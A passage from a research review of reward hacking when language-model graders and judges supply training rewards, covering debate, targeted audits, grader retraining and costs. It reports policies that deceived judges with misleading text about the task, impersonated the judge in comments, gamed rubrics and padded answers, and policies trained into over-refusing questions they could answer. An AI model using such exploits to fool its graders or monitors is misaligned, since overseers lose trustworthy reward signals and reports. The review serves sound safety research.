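Liu and colleagues looked closely at the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning grader. Late in training, its answers no longer carried out the user's request. They contained text aimed at the judge, which misrepresented what the task allowed and vouched for the answer's quality. The researchers checked about 100 answers and found the same strategy throughout. (To say that the policy deceived the judge describes the effect of this text. GRPO had only made high-scoring answers more common, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model had anything like an intention to deceive.)

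The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, missed the deception. Preliminary runs had already produced manipulative answers, so the researchers had marked where the answer began and ended in the prompt, and had told the judge to give a very poor score to any answer crafted to win a high one. After discovering the new strategy, they rewrote the prompt several times with rules aimed specifically at it, but the judge still didn't detect it.

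The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, a large model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a baseline model's. On the benchmark's 250 creative writing prompts, the policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which is almost nine times as large as the policy, won 36.4%. On 500 difficult prompts, mostly about software and mathematics, the policy won 39.1% of comparisons with a stronger baseline, o3-mini.

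The Llama policy trained with the 8B pairwise reasoning grader did even better. It won 90.8% of the creative writing comparisons and 86.2% of the difficult ones, close to the scores of OpenAI's o3 (92.4% and 86.8%). These figures are corrected for style, and without the correction the policy won 99.2% and 97.2%. This policy had also learned to deceive, and GPT-4.1 tended to accept its false account of what the user had asked for.

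The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were less successful at fooling GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy was. Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting model caused the difference, but they didn't test this.

#### What the gold scores measured

The experiment therefore doesn't show that training against reasoning graders produces better answers. The researchers interpret the jump in gold scores between steps 700 and 1,000 as a sign that the policies had found effective strategies for earning high scores, and at least one of these was deception. The slower gains before the jump may have been real improvements, but only models scored those answers.

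One would expect a late jump if the policies rarely wrote such answers at first. Lyu and colleagues studied much simpler exploits and found that exploitation began later when the policy initially collected fewer rewards from the exploit.

Both kinds of grader led to reward hacking, but scores from the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, exposed it only with the direct graders. A developer who regularly checked the policy with gpt-oss-120b would have seen its scores fall during training with a direct grader and stopped the run. With a distilled reasoning grader, the same check would have been a reason to continue. High scores from a large judge are weaker evidence of a policy's quality when the small grader used in training copies that judge more closely.

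### How a small grader passes on a large judge's blind spots

A *blind spot* is a kind of answer that a judge consistently gets wrong. One plausible explanation of these results is that the policy first finds the blind spots that a small grader doesn't share with the gold standard, perhaps because they are easy to exploit, and its gold score falls. Distillation would remove many of these, leaving mainly the blind spots that both models share. The policy would take longer to find one of those, but exploiting it would earn undeservedly high scores from both. This would also explain why the 1.7B grader failed, since a model that small may copy the reasoning too poorly to lose its own blind spots. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

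*Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that small judges fine-tuned on a large model's judgments favor answers written by that model, whatever their quality. A policy trained with such a judge could earn reward by imitating the large model's writing.

Exploits can transfer even between judges that don't share a teacher. Zhou's evidence is especially useful because the task was mathematics, where the true answers are known. When a Qwen3 policy trained on its own verdicts, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled judges from the Llama and Gemma families, and a strict ensemble from all three families still accepted 55% of them.

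Mahmoud and colleagues found much less transfer. Most of what their policy gained by exploiting GPT-4o-mini didn't carry over to their panel of frontier judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

They also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited rubric criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases the judge accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion, in 35% it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Weak and strong judges thus seem to make similar kinds of mistakes at very different rates, which would explain why some exploits transfer and many don't.

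Liu and colleagues' policy deceived GPT-OSS-120B, but when Mahmoud and colleagues used the same model as the training judge, exploitation didn't grow over time. The task may explain the difference, since checking one criterion at a time leaves less room for a misleading account of the whole request. Training length may also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs ended at about step 450, well before gold scores jumped in Liu and colleagues' study, although steps in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

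#### How much a second judge's approval adds

Approval from a second large judge, consulted as a precaution, adds less evidence than it seems to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often judges made mistakes on the same pairs of answers. Among frontier judges from different companies, the average correlation between errors was 0.42, about the same as among different Gemini models (0.40).

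*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine judges. If the average correlation is ρ, then k judges provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For this panel, that is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. These figures come from fixed sets of items, and optimization could make matters worse.

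*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and smaller open-weight judges. A less accurate open model may therefore give a more useful second opinion than another frontier model. The two judges would probably become less independent if a developer trained the open model to imitate the frontier judge.

#### When the policy inherits a judge's doubts

A judge's blind spot can harm a policy even when the policy doesn't exploit it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The policies earned 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

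With a lenient judge, the policies learned to answer everything, so the researchers made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a 9B Qwen judge accepted an answer only if it gave it at least about a 0.98 probability of being right. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96. In training, the Llama policy correctly answered 12 questions about capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before, though none of those 187 questions had appeared in training.

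When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policy correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so the refusals weren't due to lost knowledge. To confirm the cause, they copied the judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting and changed only the 12 verdicts on former states. The policy refused 5% of the capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. A developer tracking only accuracy and refusal rate wouldn't have noticed the problem, because both looked the same as under an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random.

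A majority vote of five similar-sized judges didn't help, because all five were unsure about the same questions. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the policy kept answering these questions. This doesn't prove that a stronger judge lacks the weakness, because Sonnet ran at its default threshold, where the 9B judge caused no loss either. Sonnet's advantage was that it was already useful at its default threshold. On the dataset with the capitals, the Llama policy scored 80.7 out of 100 before training. It scored 84.2 after training with Sonnet, 81.7 with the 9B judge at its default threshold, and 69.0 with the 9B judge at its strictest setting.

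### Why two studies disagree about reasoning graders

Two differences in design may explain why reasoning graders did best in Liu and colleagues' study and direct graders did best in Raychev and colleagues'. This explanation is an inference, since neither study tested it.

The two studies differ partly in how their graders learned to reason. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning graders by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward that depended only on the final verdict. Liu and colleagues trained some graders in much the same way, and those failed too. In both studies, then, reasoning graders trained by reinforcement learning alone were a poor choice, at least as judged by the studies' gold standards.

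A grader rewarded only for its verdicts may learn to write reasoning that has little to do with the quality of the answers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared graders' reasons for preferring one answer to another with those of human experts. Before training, a grader recovered 25% of the experts' reasons. Training on verdicts alone lowered this share to 21%, but when the reward also depended on giving the right reasons, it rose to 37%. The two graders chose the right answer about equally often during training, but the share of the verdict-only grader's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

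The researchers then trained a policy with each grader. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, the policy trained with the grader that had learned from reasons scored 69.1%, and the one trained with the verdict-only grader scored 62.0%. This supports the idea that supervising the reasoning improves the reward, but the seven-point difference may not mean better writing, because a deceptive policy scored 89.6% on the same benchmark.

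Distillation doesn't always help a grader much. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B grader to imitate the reasoning of an off-the-shelf Qwen3-32B, which raised its agreement with their gold standard by less than 5 percentage points, compared with 23 for reinforcement learning. The gold standard was a separate, fine-tuned model that gave verdicts without reasoning, so the small grader had no gold reasoning to learn from.

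The studies also differed in the format of their gold models. Direct graders did best in Raychev and colleagues' study, where the gold model gave direct verdicts, while distilled reasoning graders did best in Liu and colleagues' study, where it reasoned first. A shared format wasn't enough, since Liu and colleagues' reinforcement-only graders also reasoned first but did worse than the distilled ones. The best grader in each study may have been the one that most closely copied how the gold model reached its verdicts. If so, the gold ratings partly measured resemblance to the gold model, and neither study shows whether reasoning makes a grader more reliable.

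The studies also differ in subject, training algorithm and length of training. Whether the grader scores answers or compares them is a less likely explanation, because Liu and colleagues found that reasoning had the same advantage either way.

To check their result, Raychev and colleagues propose comparing their gold model with Qwen3-32B, the model they fine-tuned to make it, on human-written stories and on stories from early and late in a policy's training. Closer agreement on the late stories would support their suspicion that fine-tuned judges revert to the preferences they had before fine-tuning. The comparison would test one possible source of bias in the gold ratings, but it wouldn't separate the effects of distillation and format.

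An experiment that did so would use one large model as two gold standards, once with reasoning and once without. For each gold standard, the researchers would train a direct grader, a distilled reasoning grader and a reinforcement-only reasoning grader. They would then use each grader to train the same policy for the same number of steps. The gold standard without reasoning provides nothing to distill, so for its distilled grader they could use the large model's reasoning on answers where both modes give the same score.

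If distillation matters more than matching the gold standard's format, the policy trained with the distilled grader should rank first under both gold standards. If matching the format matters more, the policy trained with the direct grader should rank first when the gold standard gives direct verdicts. People would also have to rate the final answers without knowing which grader trained which policy, because the top-ranked policy may have learned to deceive the gold standard.

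## Prompted frontier models as the only source of reward

A developer who distrusts small graders could instead use the best general model available as the only source of reward. Reward hacking then becomes harder to detect, because detecting it requires a gold standard better than the grader, and no better model is available. Other frontier models are a poor substitute because their errors overlap. For example, a policy rewarded by gpt-oss-120b learned to write text that also deceived GPT-4.1. The most informative experiments therefore use tasks whose correct answers the researchers know but the judge doesn't see.

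Most of these experiments use cheaper judges than the frontier models this report is about. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku are general models from leading companies, but the same companies have stronger ones. Applying the results to the strongest models of late 2026 is an extrapolation.

### A judge that the policy outgrew

In Google DeepMind's debate study, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on AIME-style problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. It read the problem and the policy's visible solution, but not the reference answer or the policy's private reasoning, and decided whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of eight sampled verdicts in the policy's favor.

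Flash Lite, the judge, could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the run. The researchers chose this arrangement because they expect developers to use one generation of models to train the next. It makes judging difficult. Yue and Vance cite earlier evidence that judges without a reference struggle to assess answers to questions they can't answer themselves, which for Flash Lite was about a third of these problems.

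To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ),

where TP and FP count the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of about 0. Plain accuracy can hide a failure. Suppose 73 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 72 of those and 26 of the 27 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 73%, but its MCC is only 0.07.

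When the judge alone supplied the reward, that reward kept rising while MCC declined and true accuracy peaked and then fell.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, with an opposing debater | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training with the judge improved the policy's mathematics somewhat before the decline. Training with Wang's judges of up to 8B parameters, which had to answer without reasoning, produced almost no improvement.

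In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues write that a lone policy learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried. The paper's setups cover a narrow range, since they all pair the same policy with Flash Lite or a weakened version of it. Kenton and colleagues also hypothesize that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Testing that hypothesis would require much stronger judges.

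The policy used crude exploits, such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The rate of these comments reached about 90% by the time training was 30% complete and almost 100% by 60%. The policy also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Testing on held-out problems did little to reveal that the model was exploiting the judge. The gap between training and held-out reward was much smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it was based on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A rise in the judge's reward on new prompts may therefore mean that an exploit is generalizing.

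#### Adding an opponent

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it. The judge then read both the solution and the critique. If the solver's reward was r, the critic's was 1 − r. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was also higher, which closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points (about 45%) between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. The plateau probably matters more in practice, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

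Debate also slowed training, because the learning rate was four times lower and only half of each batch trained the solver. This may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, but it less obviously explains the higher peak.

The critic hacked the judge as well. In preliminary runs without a length limit, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The main results depend on limits of 50 to 150 words. Even with these limits, the critic quibbled about the wording of problems, used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent debate experiment with a Qwen3 policy, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

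To test how much the judge's ability mattered, the researchers switched off Flash Lite's private reasoning and limited its visible reply to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy hacked this weaker judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic helped less than it had with the normal judge, partly because the critic now routinely invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver answer the critic raised accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with one critique, although the extra turn had not helped with the normal judge.

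Simpler changes didn't work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy hacked it faster. Making the policy write short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and hastened the decline.

In a side experiment, the critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers used the correct answers to reward it, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing Flash Lite of the truth. This suggests that a developer with some labelled answers might do better to fine-tune a grader than to train a critic to persuade a fixed judge. But the solver was frozen, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fine-tuned classifier would have stayed reliable as a reward for a solver that was still learning.

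### Loopholes that a prompt can describe

A policy can exploit a judge without any change to the policy's weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the policy and GPT-5-mini as the judge. A frontier model read the policy's answers and rewards and repeatedly rewrote the policy's instructions, keeping revisions that earned higher rewards.

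Two of the three tasks deliberately rewarded the policy for choosing a planted wrong answer or for agreeing with a trusting user's delusion. These tasks show whether a policy learns to exploit a loophole under optimization, but not whether GPT-5-mini has such a loophole.

The third task, Word Chain, does test the judge. The policy has to link two words through familiar phrases, then list every reason a link might be invalid. GPT-5-mini reads this self-criticism before it judges the links, so honest criticism can lower the policy's score. Here hacking meant leaving out the criticism or neutralizing it, for example by asserting that every link was valid.

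Across the tasks, optimization generally increased hacking and lowered true quality. GPT-5 classified answers as hacks or non-hacks, and people who labelled a sample agreed with the study's automated judges on 88% of labels. But GPT-5-mini supplied the parts of the true score that had to be comparable with the reward, so GPT-5 wasn't an independent gold standard for everything.

Finding these loopholes took relatively few answers from the policy; reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many to converge. But in most runs the optimizer was explicitly asked to look for hacks, and an ordinary search might have taken longer. The loopholes were easy to read in the optimized instructions, and deleting the relevant passages reduced hacking.

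Wahi saw a similar exploit in an automated loop for finding defects in code. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that used certain technical terms, so the optimizer had the agent start every explanation with boilerplate containing them. The score rose, but the agent was no more precise at identifying defects.

### Errors that leave the ranking intact

Some judge errors are harmless. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. In this task, a set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's requests based on ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so the program can list every minimal set of features that settles a given decision. A policy with about 4 billion parameters had to explain the decisions, and the exact reward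 was the F1 score for the features it cited, minus small penalties.

Suppose the rules block a request because it sends passwords to an outside domain. An explanation that cites only those two features scores 1. One that cites those two and six others has a precision of 2/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.4.

The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps with the exact reward and with defective versions of it. The policy's true score started at 0.731. When a cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

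| Reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checker's copy of the rules lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Claude Haiku identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Only the allow-or-block decision counts | 0.714 |
| Recall counts, precision doesn't | 0.692 |
| Credit for citing enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last two rewards do not penalize padding, and the policy learned to cite more and more irrelevant features. When the reward depended only on the decision, nearly every answer earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps. The checker with the missing rule scored the final policies more than 0.3 too low, but this did no harm because it usually ranked the explanations correctly and the training method, like GRPO, used only reward differences within a group.

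The researchers summarize the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with exact rewards, as

damage ≈ β · s · u.

Here s is the probability that a reward scores the worse of two explanations higher, and u is the share of training steps in which rewards differed within a group. The coefficient β was 1.81 for rewards that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For Haiku, s was 0.090 and u was 124/150, which predicts a loss of about 0.06, but the actual loss was 0.006. In a second implementation, overrating again did more damage than underrating, but the coefficients were much smaller.

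Haiku's success is weak evidence about how well frontier models judge quality. Haiku only had to report which features an explanation cited, and the program handled the rest of the scoring, so persuasive writing had little opportunity to affect the reward. The study also included only one run with Haiku. It does support measuring how often a judge ranks two answers wrongly before training against that judge.

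### Probabilities and yes-or-no verdicts in safety training

A judge that reports a probability can rank answers that a yes-or-no verdict would leave tied. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a *decision model*, a language model with a trained output layer that assigns probabilities to the options of a multiple-choice question. Using a decision model as the reward, without reference answers, raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on a math benchmark by 4.65 points. This reward still helped on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, but less than rewards based on the answer key. According to the paper, Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, so a gain alone is weak evidence that the judge was right.

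Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a commercial decision model, for safety training in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. (They are a different team from the Lee and colleagues who trained policies to summarize Reddit posts.) Jev is not a prompted frontier model, but the study includes GPT-4o-mini for comparison.

On harmful prompts, the main reward was 1 minus Jev's probability that the answer would help someone cause harm. On other prompts, it was 1 minus the probability that the answer was a refusal. The researchers also tried reducing Jev's harm probability to yes or no, replacing it with a yes-or-no verdict from GPT-4o-mini, and adding a helpfulness score on the other prompts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps.

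In the table, attack success is the share of 300 harmful requests that a policy fulfilled, according to a separate classifier. The win rate compares the trained policy with the untrained one on ordinary instructions, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Each pair of figures comes from two runs.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Llama, attack success | Llama, win rate | Qwen, attack success | Qwen, win rate |
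|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.7% | 50% | 24.0% | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 22.7%, 34.1% | 5.3%, 4.7% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Jev's yes or no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 27.5%, 33.9% | not run | not run |
| GPT-4o-mini's yes or no | 6.0%, 7.7% | 25.3%, 33.1% | 17.0%, 19.7% | 17.8%, 25.6% |
| Jev's probability, with helpfulness elsewhere | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59.4%, 53.2% | 2.7%, 11.7% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

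Jev's probability made both policies safer without a reward model trained for the purpose, but it also made them less helpful. The two Qwen policies refused 48% and 77% of a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, up from 18%. Adding the helpfulness score raised the Llama policies' win rates above their original level and brought Qwen's nearly back to theirs, though the Qwen policies still refused more of the harmless prompts than before training.

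Jev's yes-or-no reward was clearly worse than its probability reward on attack success in only one of two runs. Harmful answers that Jev passed with at least 93% confidence are better evidence of a difference. In the main Llama run with probability rewards, their share of all answers to harmful prompts fell from 1.48% to 0.54%, as measured by another safety model, Qwen3Guard. With yes-or-no rewards, that share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. The yes-or-no reward also left 92% of groups on harmful prompts with no reward differences to learn from, compared with 70–75% for probabilities.

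Qwen3Guard greatly overestimated the amount of harm. Of the answers it flagged but Jev confidently passed, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful."

The study also tested frontier judges on ten answers that Jev had confidently passed but that the final human label marked as harmful. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged at most one. Much more capable models therefore seem to miss the same kinds of harmful answers. But ten answers are very few, and in no case had both human annotators independently called the answer harmful, so many may have been borderline. Neither frontier model supplied rewards for training.

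### Rubrics that reward the wrong improvements

The unhelpful Llama and Qwen policies could score well without misleading Jev, because the reward didn't measure whether an answer was useful. Rubrics can leave similar gaps, even with a strong judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the policy exploited the judge's errors far less. A frontier model might not have reduced those errors much further. On medical criteria, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the researchers' three frontier judges 92.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for GPT-OSS-120B.

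The researchers then asked the three frontier judges to compare answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

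The rubrics probably contributed to this, because criteria that rewarded answers for including things carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether a claim was true or whether the answer had avoided something undesirable. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. The researchers call this evidence correlational because they didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics.

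This changes how to interpret the same policy's steady improvement on HealthBench. Inclusion criteria account for 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, and the judges without rubrics preferred the untrained policy on HealthBench prompts too.

Overall quality fell less when the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, provided the reward. In medicine, quality ratings made without rubrics fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. These ratings also come from models, and people might weigh completeness against brevity differently.

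Judges of systems that look up documents before answering can have the same kind of gap. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which evaluates a system for screening possible violations of environmental law, points out that a common "faithfulness" score compares a report only with the documents the system retrieved. A report that accurately cites the wrong permit condition can still count as faithful. The paper does not train a policy on this score, but a policy rewarded only for faithfulness would have no incentive to find the right document.

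Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to monitor training without a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sample answers, and calculate

Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the answers the policy writes without seeing the rubric become more like those it would write with the rubric. Within each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the frontier judges' rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a developer using Δ to decide when to stop would have stopped while the training reward was still rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, Δ kept approaching zero until the end of training, although the judges without rubrics preferred the untrained policy.

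## Retraining, auditing and combining graders, and what each costs

A developer can combine graders or retrain one during a run. A small grader is cheap enough to score every answer and to retrain as the policy's answers change. A frontier judge costs far more per answer, and the company that sells it usually doesn't let users change its weights. But the judge can check some of the small grader's scores or label new answers for retraining it.

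### What a judgment costs

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on an open-weight model from Nvidia, describes GRPO steps that each use 128 prompts with 16 answers per prompt. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run of 170 steps. A run of 170 steps at Nemotron's batch size would need 128 × 16 × 170 = 348,160 judgments.

Suppose a frontier judge reads 2,000 tokens per judgment and writes 500, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Each judgment then costs 0.9 cents, and the run costs about $3,100. (All prices and token counts in this estimate are assumptions. Real prices vary by model and change often.)

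A 4B grader that outputs only a score needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. The whole run therefore takes 2 × (4 × 10⁹) × 2,000 × 348,160 ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A GPU that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about five hours, which costs about $15 at $3 an hour.

| How the developer scores the run | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 4B grader, score only | $15 |
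| Same grader, retrained every 10 steps on 2,000 new answers that the judge labels | $330 |
| Frontier judge, 500 tokens per verdict | $3,100 |
| Frontier judge, 5,000 tokens per verdict | $18,800 |
| Frontier judge, comparing every pair of answers to a prompt | at least $23,500 |

In the second row, the judge labels about a tenth of the answers, and those labels make up nearly all of the cost. A developer could score nine runs this way for the price of one run with the judge alone. The saving is only worthwhile if the grader stays reliable for ten steps at a time. Singh and colleagues found that retraining on newer answers raised accuracy, but they didn't train a policy against the retrained judges.

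The small grader's cost advantage shrinks if it writes out its reasoning before scoring. $3,100 is a modest sum for a company that trains large models, so cost alone is a weak reason to avoid a frontier judge for a single short run. Cost matters more for long runs, long reasoning and research that compares dozens of policies.

Comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a method that takes 16 per prompt, in which the grader compares each answer only with the next one, and the last with the first. Each answer appears once in first position and once in second, which helps cancel any position bias.

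A developer who can't retrain a judge can still add another check. In training experiments with *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the policy learned to put increasingly complex strings of code into its actions, which led the judge to accept wrong actions. Adding a general check on style stopped this. Such patches don't always work, as Liu and colleagues found when they rewrote their judge's prompt.

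### Checking a fraction of the answers

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Li team that tested PrefBERT) studied how to allocate a limited number of reliable checks. A weak check scored every answer, and a strong check examined some of the answers the weak one accepted. Both checks were programs, so applying the results to a small grader and a frontier judge is an extrapolation.

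In one task, a 4B policy solved LeetCode programming problems. It could pass the weak check by supplying its own test function. The strong check ran the real tests. In the other task, Countdown-Code, a 3B policy had to reach a target number by arithmetic and could cheat by changing the target. Training started from policies that already cheated in about a quarter of their answers and ran for 40 more steps.

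The size of the penalty for a caught hack was crucial. In the LeetCode task, an accepted answer earned 3.5 and a well-formed failure earned 0.5. In a group of four hacks and twelve failures, GRPO gives each hack an advantage of +1.68 if there is no strong check. If a strong check lowers the hacks' reward to 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. If it lowers their reward to −2.5, as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, each hack's advantage becomes −1.68 and training makes hacks less likely.

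The choice of which groups get the strong check also matters because an undetected hack gains most in a group with few accepted answers, as with "{" on hard math problems. In a group of 16 answers, the hack's advantage is 2.56 when the weak check accepts two and 0.56 when it accepts twelve, provided the rejected answers are all well-formed failures. Li and colleagues' preferred method therefore applies the strong check first to the groups with the fewest accepted answers.

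The table shows the share of LeetCode answers that were hacks in the last ten steps. Ranges cover three runs.

| Accepted answers that get the strong check | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 53% |
| A third, chosen at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third, from random groups | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| A third, from the groups with the fewest accepted answers | −2.5 | near 0% |
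| All those in the 8 groups with the fewest | 0.5 | 46% |
| All those in the 8 groups with the fewest | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% |

Checking a randomly chosen third of the accepted answers did almost nothing to stop the hacks, but checking a targeted third eliminated them. Targeted checking also used about half as many strong checks as random checking, because fewer answers were accepted as the hacks disappeared.

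Checking 20% of accepted answers was enough in both runs, but 10% was too little, and the hack rate ended at 40% and 45%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a general condition consistent with this, which is that partial checking works when the corrections outweigh the pressure toward hacking. In one run, Li and colleagues made 10% checking work by multiplying the corrections by about three.

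Developers could estimate in advance whether a budget is large enough. The researchers calculated how much, on average, training would reinforce or discourage hacks on a fixed set of about 1,000 prompts. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of this average correctly predicted whether hacking would persist.

Another option is to check answers at random and enlarge each correction to compensate for the unchecked hacks. On average, this gives the same rewards as checking everything. In Countdown-Code it also suppressed hacking, but the final policies were 6.1 to 11.8 points less accurate on new problems than those trained with the targeted method, probably because the large, irregular corrections made training noisier. A policy trained with every accepted answer checked was within about two points of those trained with the targeted method, which used 28% as many checks.

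Removing hacks didn't always improve the policy's real ability. On new LeetCode problems, policies trained with checks on random groups cheated in 49% to 62% of answers, while those trained with targeted checks cheated in at most 0.3%. The researchers detected no difference in how many problems the two sets of policies solved.

If a small grader accepted half the answers in the cost estimate and a frontier judge checked a third of those, the judge's bill would fall from $3,100 to about $520. But the researchers assume the strong check is reliable, and a frontier judge isn't. If the judge misses the same hacks as the small grader, checking more answers won't catch them.

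### Training graders on their own mistakes

Adding known exploit strings to a checker's training data can fix known weaknesses. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method of searching for unknown weaknesses, and tests it on two safety preference datasets. REFORM starts with the 5% of training comparisons that are easiest for the grader and searches for new answer variants that the grader scores wrongly.

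To find good answers that the grader scores too low, REFORM uses a language model that tends to write good answers. At each position, it takes the model's most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the grader's score while keeping the text fluent. To find bad answers that the grader scores too high, it uses a model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. It keeps a new answer only if the grader ranks it wrongly against the other answer in the original comparison. REFORM then adds the corrected comparisons to the training data and retrains the grader from scratch.

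This added about 10% more comparisons. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs, that is about three and nine fewer correct. But the 7B and 14B graders generally lost less accuracy when another model padded the answers, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. Resistance to added capital letters got slightly worse in some cases.

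Gemini rated policies trained with the repaired grader about as good as those trained with the original, or slightly better. This is weak evidence about overoptimization, because best-of-n used only 16 answers and the PPO runs stopped early. The labels are also partly assumed, since the method treats all of the first language model's outputs as good and all of the second's as bad. GPT-4 and Gemini mostly agreed with these labels on the samples they checked.

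The search calls the grader many times for every answer it writes. That is practical with a small local grader but would be very expensive with a frontier judge. The developer also couldn't correct the frontier judge's weights afterwards.

#### A critic that learns alongside the policy

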